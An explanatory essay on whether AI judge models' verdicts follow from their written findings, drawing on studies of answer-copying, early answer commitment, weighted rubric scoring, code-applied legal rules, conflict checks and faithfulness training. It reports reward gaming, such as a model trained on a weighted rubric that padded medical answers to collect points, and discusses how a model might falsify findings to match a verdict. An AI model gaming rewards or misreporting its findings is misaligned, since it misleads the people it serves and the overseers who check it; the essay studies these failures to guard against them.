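A verdict line may just repeat a conclusion that the explanation has already stated, as Xu's labels did. Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Last Word Often Wins*, using school mathematics problems. Each model received a problem and a worked solution in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer, and then had to give the answer.

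| Model | Right when the last line was right | Right when the last line was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96% | 94% |

Mistral-7B repeated the wrong answer in 98% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 48%. Larger models were less affected, but the tests weren't identical. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B were given a weaker version of the wrong last line than Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were. Qwen2.5-7B got 41% of problems right with the weaker version and none with the stronger one, so the advantage of size is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

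Garcia also tried false steps followed by a correct answer line. Qwen2.5-3B then gave the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 40% when the steps were correct and the answer line was wrong. In a related test with no answer line, the model got 58% right, so it wasn't simply unable to use the steps.

These results undermine a common way of testing whether reasoning matters, which Tamera Lanham and colleagues used in 2023. Researchers corrupt one part of the reasoning and take a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the model relied on that part. Garcia ran a test of this kind on Qwen2.5-3B. Corrupting the last third of the solution, which contained the line stating the answer, cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third had no effect. Once Garcia removed that line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points and corrupting the middle third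 lowered it by 6, so the original result mostly reflected where the answer was written. The edits by Cox and colleagues don't have this flaw, because GPT-5 was instructed not to state the opposite answer.

A findings-first format should keep the overall conclusion out of the findings. If a model writes "receipt, no", then "the customer qualifies", then "refund due", the verdict agrees with the sentence before it but contradicts the finding that matters. An auditor who looks mainly at the end of the explanation could easily approve the verdict.

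Most of Garcia's tests used solutions that the model hadn't written, but Qwen2.5-3B behaved similarly with its own. It followed a wrong last line 69% of the time in its own solutions and 63% of the time in supplied ones, a difference that chance could explain. The position of the wrong answer had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when the same answer appeared in a heading before the problem.

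Findings can also fail to produce a verdict because they are compatible with more than one. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. One document called Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted this under one prompt and rejected it under another. Both times it noted that Seki was an amateur astronomer, co-discovered a comet and taught the guitar. None of those facts rules out a career in politics.

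In 71 pairs where a model gave opposite answers to the same question, the two explanations were almost as similar as explanations for matching answers (0.784 versus 0.817, where unrelated explanations scored 0.14). The score measures overall similarity, so it could miss a decisive "not". The prompts also gave different instructions about trusting the document, which was a reason for the answers to differ. Still, someone who read only the facts about Seki couldn't have worked out which answer followed. A form with the question "Did Seki hold or seek political office?" would have forced the model to take a position on the point that mattered.

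### Tasks on which the reasoning matters

Garcia also tested whether models settle on answers early when they write their own solutions to the mathematics problems. After each step, the model had to stop and answer at once. Qwen2.5-3B was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% correctly after the first step. The model therefore needs its own steps to reach an answer, even though it copies a wrong last line from a finished solution.

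Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared easy and hard questions on much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used a probe to predict the final answer from the activations at each point, and had another model guess it from the text so far. On MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe could predict the answer well before the other model could. In 41% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from the start and stayed that way. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe began near chance, and its accuracy rose at almost the same rate as the text-reading model's. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.417 on MMLU. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B (0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU), so some of its reasoning on hard questions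 may still have come after it had decided.

Reasoning sometimes corrected an early answer even on the easier test. When asked what a line of Python code would print, DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% confidence in the answer that fits Python 2. Its text then mentioned that the question specified Python 3, where the syntax is different, and both its written and internal answers changed. Such reconsiderations were about half as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout, which suggests that they usually reflect real doubt.

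Zahedi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma-3-4B. The correct answer was already the most readable word before any reasoning for 89% to 92% of questions that required looking something up, and for 39% to 63% of those that required several steps. On ordering puzzles, the model worked out the answer only as it wrote the last steps. Cox and colleagues used a different method, probes, which also did worst on ordering puzzles.

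Findings can expose an error even when the model has already decided, as the steered models' reasons often did. They might also bring out information that the model has but its verdict doesn't reflect. On a test designed to make the worse answer look better, the verdicts of Mukherjee and Sitaram's judge models matched human labels only 46% of the time. Probes trained on the same models' activations matched the labels 85% of the time, or 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The study didn't test whether written findings would bring out any of this information.

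Writing out the findings probably affects the verdict more for some of the shop's three conditions than for others. A model can look up whether the customer mentions a receipt, and it has probably reached its answer before it writes the line. Whether a crumpled slip counts as a receipt is closer to the questions about social acceptability, on which models also reached their answers early and didn't often change them. Writing out the finding is most likely to change the verdict when the model has to count the days between a purchase in late January and a request in early March, because that takes several steps.

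## Computing or checking the verdict from the findings

A model can state the finding that matters and still ignore it when it gives a score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judge models with expert graders of students' mathematics, describes two cases in which the judge model named the student's key error and then gave too high a score.

Developers have stronger options than requiring the model to write its findings before its verdict. They can have code work out the verdict from the findings, much as a judge enters judgment on a jury's answers. They can have an auditor look for conflicts and send inconsistent outputs back to the model, much as a judge tells a jury to reconsider. They can also train the model to write reasons that match what it does, which has no real counterpart in court.

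### Code that applies the rule

With a line of code applying the shop's rule, the verdict can't contradict the findings, but it also can't be better than they are.

Suppose the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. When a customer meets all three conditions, the model gets every answer right 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time, so the code wrongly refuses 14.3% of valid requests. If the same model grants 92% of those requests when it writes its own verdict, its verdicts must contradict its findings at least 6.3% of the time. Switching to code would remove these contradictions but wrongly refuse about six more of every hundred qualifying customers.

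The opposite is just as possible. A model with accurate findings may apply the policy badly, and then code would help.

### Weighted scores

Many judge models use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, in which no single criterion settles the outcome. The usual computed verdict is then a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a judge model mark each criterion as met (*c* = 1) or not met (*c* = 0), and calculated

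score = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

The weights *w* were set by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known mistake.

One of their sample questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours to treat severe acidosis. Correcting the acidosis fully would take 780 units, but doing so too quickly is dangerous, so the reference answer is about 150. The table shows how their weights score two invented answers, one with a thorough explanation but the wrong dose, and one with the right dose but little else.

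| Criterion | Weight | Thorough, wrong dose | Brief, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full amount | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the test result | 0.3 | Yes | No |
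| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | 5.3 | **81%** | **68%** |

With a pass mark of 75%, the code would accept the wrong dose and reject the right one. Every finding is true and each verdict follows from the findings, so the weights and the pass mark are at fault.

Gunjal and colleagues compared this method with having the judge model read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. They used each kind of score to train a small model on medical and scientific questions. The single score gave the best results overall, and the researchers describe fixed weighted sums as potentially "brittle", though easier to interpret. But like a jury returning a general verdict, the judge that gave a single score wrote no separate findings, so nobody could check it for contradictions.

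*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines why a weighted sum can do badly. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, keeping the wording of the criteria fixed and changing only how they turned the judge's assessments into a score. They measured *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria written by doctors.

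| Scoring rule used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With the weighted sum, the model learned to make up for missing the important decision by collecting easier points. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. The researchers could predict this before any training, because adding the name of a relevant item to an answer without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Changing the weights didn't help, since appropriateness was then 25.3.

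Grouping the criteria works more like the refund policy, because one failed criterion loses the credit for the whole group. But the judge model decided whether all the criteria in a group held, and no code checked its decision. The model was therefore applying part of the rule again, and a contradiction could again go unnoticed.

Training is an unusually hard test of a scoring rule, because the model adapts to whatever the rule rewards. The rule seems to matter less when a judge only assesses existing answers. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the judge's assessments fixed and tried other weights and a hierarchical average, but neither improved accuracy consistently. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, new weights raised accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points.

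Criteria with equal weights may still affect the total unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that when a judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no, the gap between meeting a criterion and missing it can be larger for some criteria than for others. If a judge's scores run from 0.2 to 0.9 on one criterion and from 0.6 to 0.7 on another, meeting the first adds seven times as much as meeting the second. A simple sum also treats criteria as independent even when some make sense only if others hold, which is the flaw *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) deals with. For example, an answer can earn points for justifying a wrong dose. The percentage question on the jury form in *Brown* had a similar flaw.

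Computed scores seem to make different judge models agree more. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) had ten models assess predictions of how Korean courts would decide real cases. Each model either marked the legal issues one by one, and a formula turned the marks into a score out of 10, or gave one overall rating out of 10 with the court's full judgment available. The models agreed with one another more when the formula produced the score. Two groups of lawyers who marked the issues one by one also agreed closely (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while the GPT and Gemini models' agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74. The researchers compared one of these models with the lawyers in detail and found it more lenient about whether a prediction had covered an issue and resolved it correctly. Judge models can therefore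 agree with one another partly because they share this leniency.

The formula in that study gives 5 points for the right final order, 2 for covering the issues and 3 for resolving them correctly. A prediction that resolves every issue correctly but states the wrong order gets 5 points, the same as one that states the right order without addressing any of the issues. The first prediction comes very close to contradicting itself, since the researchers chose cases in which the law determined the outcome, but the total alone wouldn't distinguish it from a lucky guess.

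### Legal rules written as programs

The clearest evidence for using code comes from legal citations. American lawyers follow the *Bluebook*, a long, detailed manual on how to cite cases, statutes and other sources. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning mode off, wrote 42.2% of citations correctly unaided and 63.1% with the relevant rules in its prompt. When the model only filled in fields such as the case name, volume and page, and a program applied the rules, accuracy was roughly double the unaided figure.

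Given correct fields, the program got every citation on the original test right and 98.2% of 228 new ones. Nearly all of the combined system's errors must therefore have come from the fields, which are the findings here. The model was much better at identifying the facts than at applying the rules, even when it was given the rules.

Citation rules suit this treatment because they leave little room for judgment. Results in tax law are less favourable. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that reasoning models working alone had the highest accuracy, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 91.79% at judging whether a legal conclusion followed from the facts. Systems that passed the logic to a separate program did not clearly do better. The studies it reviews used different models and measures, so this comparison is rougher than the one on citations.

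Rules with vague elements are harder to handle. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) describes a system for a Dutch law that lets the administrator of a bankrupt estate undo certain earlier transactions. In its example, a director sells the company car to himself months before the bankruptcy and offsets the price against a loan he says he made to the company. The outcome depends partly on whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed the creditors and whether the people involved knew or should have known that it would. Language models answer these questions using past judgments, and a hand-written program derives the result from the answers.

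On ten test cases, the system handled most elements reasonably well but had more trouble with knowledge. That element required eight yes-or-no answers, including whether the parties were connected and whether either had rebutted a legal presumption that they knew. Ten cases are too few to give a useful error rate, but one would expect knowledge to be the weak point because it depends most on judgment.

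Writing the program also forced the team to settle points that the statute leaves open, such as which date falls a year before 29 February (they chose 28 February) and whether the debtor and the other party could rebut the presumption separately. A model deciding each case might settle such a point differently from one case to the next, whereas a mistake in the program affects every case to which it applies.

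Each routine in the system has no access to the others' answers, so an early answer can't influence a later one, but the answers can conflict. A judge would have to stop at an irreconcilable conflict, but a program will continue unless a programmer has written a check for it.

Some systems use a program but leave the final verdict to a model. In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025), models put forward facts and statutes for the prosecution and the defence, a logic program checks them, and another model writes the decision. The researchers report better verdicts than language models produce alone. But the decision is again a general verdict, and nothing in the design forces it to match what the program found.

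### A staged system that failed the exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* splits the work for the Polish exam into stages, and shows both the strength of computed verdicts and how little of a case they may cover. In the first stage, a model extracted facts such as the filing date, the fee paid and where the contract notice had appeared. Code then calculated the appeal deadline and assembled the text on formal requirements from fixed sentences. On 101 test cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no items and 98.1% on dates, amounts and similar items.

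Those averages slightly overstate how well the system performs. Only 4% of the appeals in the data were late, so a model that called every appeal timely would be right 96% of the time. When a case description left out a formal requirement, the system assumed that the party had met it, much as *Rule 49* supplies a missing finding that agrees with the judgment.

In the second stage, models decided the merits and wrote the judgment. The official examiners gave GPT-4.1 37 points out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8, against a pass mark of 50. All three got zero for their use of legal provisions. In Bielik's judgment, the ruling conflicted with the justification, particularly on who should pay the costs. Claude's judgment contained mistakes about procedural deadlines, which the first stage was partly meant to settle. Calculating a deadline correctly in the first stage helps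 only if the model has to use that deadline in the judgment.

These were 2025 models, and deciding the merits is much harder than copying out a date, so the gap between the stages doesn't measure the benefit of code. GPT-4o scored the same three judgments 88, 90 and 85, which is more worrying for anyone who plans to rely on an auditor.

### Sending a conflict back

If an auditor sees the finding "receipt, no" above the verdict "refund due", the developer can return the answer to the model. The model could then change the verdict to "no refund" or the finding to "receipt, yes". Either change would pass a second check, but the customer would get a refund only with the second.

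The available tests mostly count how many final answers improve. In *VERDICT*, Kalra and Tang (2025) describe their company's software for building judge systems. In one test, GPT-4o judged whether answers to expert questions were factual and explained its judgment, and a second call to GPT-4o checked the result. A system combining three such pairs scored 79.17%, compared with 64.67% for a single GPT-4o judge. Because the system also used three judges instead of one, the checking may account for only part of the gain.

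Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, tracked individual corrections. A small model solved each problem three times, and the system looked for claims where the three solutions conflicted. A larger model checked the disputed claims without being told the final answers. If the larger model rejected a claim that the majority answer depended on, and its evidence favoured one of the other answers, the small model wrote a new solution.

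In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and another 60 leave. The question is how many are still out. The three solutions gave 90, 15 and 75. Because no answer had a majority, the system started from the first solution, which added 30 and 60 but left out the 15 that returned. The checker worked out the number from the problem, and the new solution gave the correct answer, 75.

Each small model answered 4,868 questions. The procedure corrected 63 of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and changed 29 right ones to wrong, while for Llama 3.1 8B it corrected 38 and changed 7 to wrong. Average accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point because the procedure rarely intervened. It detected conflicts between separate solutions, so it would have missed an answer that contradicted itself in the same way all three times.

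Liu and colleagues also tested a choice similar to the one *Rule 49* gives a judge, who can enter judgment on the jury's answers or send the jury back. With Qwen, they replayed the same conflicts but adopted the existing answer that the checker's evidence supported, without asking for a new solution. This corrected more errors (85) than asking again did, but it also changed many more right answers to wrong ones (54). Asking again had a slightly larger net gain, 34 answers instead of 31.

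Those counts cover final answers, not the claims the model changed to reach them. To find out which part the model repairs, a developer could save both versions of each response sent back for revision and check every finding against the facts. The developer would also have to include some consistent answers that the auditor wrongly flagged, because a model told to reconsider may change an answer that was right.

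Sometimes the finding is wrong rather than the verdict, as Lyu and colleagues' experiment showed. It would be safer for the shop to ask a fresh model the disputed question, giving it the request and the envelope but not the earlier verdict. If the model finds a receipt, the earlier finding was wrong, and if it doesn't, the verdict was wrong. Liu and colleagues' checker followed the same principle.

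The shop could also show the customer the findings before reaching a verdict. A customer who reads "receipt, no" can reply that the receipt is in the envelope. This would catch even a false finding that agrees with the refusal. But it would mostly catch errors that hurt the customer, because few customers will volunteer that they opened an item the findings list as unopened.

People who deal with public agencies usually see the reasons for a decision only after it is made. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that existing systems combining language models with formal logic did not check whether agencies' explanations, such as benefits letters, satisfy the law that authorises the decision. This check would be stricter than comparing the letter with the verdict, because a refusal can follow from a reason that the law doesn't recognise.

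### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen found a way to test a model's reasoning without reading its explanation. Their longest prompt required the model to write a corrected version of any program it rejected. If the original was faulty, the corrected version should behave differently, and a computer can check this by running both.

Whenever a model answers "no" and supplies a fix, their filter runs the original program and the fixed one on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement.

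| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Changes the verdict to "yes" |
| Passes | Fails | Changes the verdict to "yes" |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the "no" |
| Fails | Fails | Drops the extra tests and lets the model judge again up to twice, showing it the failed tests; keeps the "no" if that settles nothing |

The results below are averages over the five models.

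| Test set | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

With the filter, there were about 38 fewer false rejections per hundred correct programs on HumanEval, and about one more false acceptance per hundred buggy ones. Jin and Chen attribute the larger rise in false acceptances on QuixBugs to its thinner tests, which some buggy programs pass. Gemini's false acceptances fell on two of the three test sets, even though the filter can only turn a "no" into a "yes" and so can't reduce them. The figures before and after filtering therefore probably come from separate runs, and the smallest changes may be noise.

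GPT-4o's false rejections on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%. A consistency check would have had a far smaller effect, because hardly any of the false rejections contained a contradiction. Only testing the claims against something outside the text revealed the errors.

The proposed fix affects the final verdict less than the name suggests, because in the first three rows of the table the verdict depends only on whether the original program passes. A developer who already had tests that good could run them on the original program and skip the review. The fix would be more valuable where tests are scarce, since a person could look at exactly where the two programs behave differently. Jin and Chen didn't test the filter in that situation.

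The remaining false rejections are also odd, because a correct program should pass the benchmark's own tests. Many probably come from GPT-4o's extra tests. If one of these checks for something outside the requirement, the correct original program fails it, and a fix that passes it looks like a genuine repair. The extra tests then reintroduce the fault that the filter was meant to remove.

### Training the model

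In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train models to write reasoning that reveals what their answers depend on. They add a hint to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and record the model's reasoning and answer. They also record its answer without the hint. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the question with the hint, along with the reasoning and answer, and predicts the first model's answer without the hint. They reward the reasoning if the prediction is right.

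For the simulator to predict well, the reasoning has to name the hint as a cause when, and only when, the hint changed the answer. If the reasoning leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it until the prediction is correct, up to ten times. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original less likely.

With GPT-OSS-120B, training raised the simulator's score by about 35 points out of 100 on a measure that balances detecting a hint's influence against false alarms. On more general changes to the questions, such as replacing "most" with "least", prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The benefit did not extend to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. Rewriting was about five times as efficient as only rewarding good samples.

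The reward doesn't require the reasoning to justify the answer. Suppose a customer writes that the manager has already approved a refund, and the model grants it while falsely claiming to have seen a receipt. After this training, the model might write that there is no receipt and that it is relying on the customer's claim, but still grant the refund. The answer would then openly contradict the shop's policy, whereas before, the false finding hid the contradiction. A developer who counted only contradictions would think the training had made the model worse.

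Directly rewarding agreement between findings and verdict would encourage a model to change its findings to fit its verdict. The model can get the reward by correcting the verdict, but also by changing the finding "receipt, no" to "receipt, yes".

Adding a reward for the right verdict only partly solves this. When a refund is due, only the true set of answers agrees with the verdict, but when no refund is due, seven of the eight possible sets agree with it, and six of those are false. A model that wrote "receipt, no" under every refusal would get full marks, even when this misled a customer who had provided a receipt but returned the item too late.

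Models find such shortcuts in training, as the model that learned to bury its medical advice did. Lee and colleagues saw a milder version when they used their legal rubric as a reward, and the trained model resolved issues more accurately but covered fewer of them. To prevent this shortcut in refund decisions, the developer would have to check each finding against the facts during training, at least for a sample of refusals, and reward the findings separately from the verdict.
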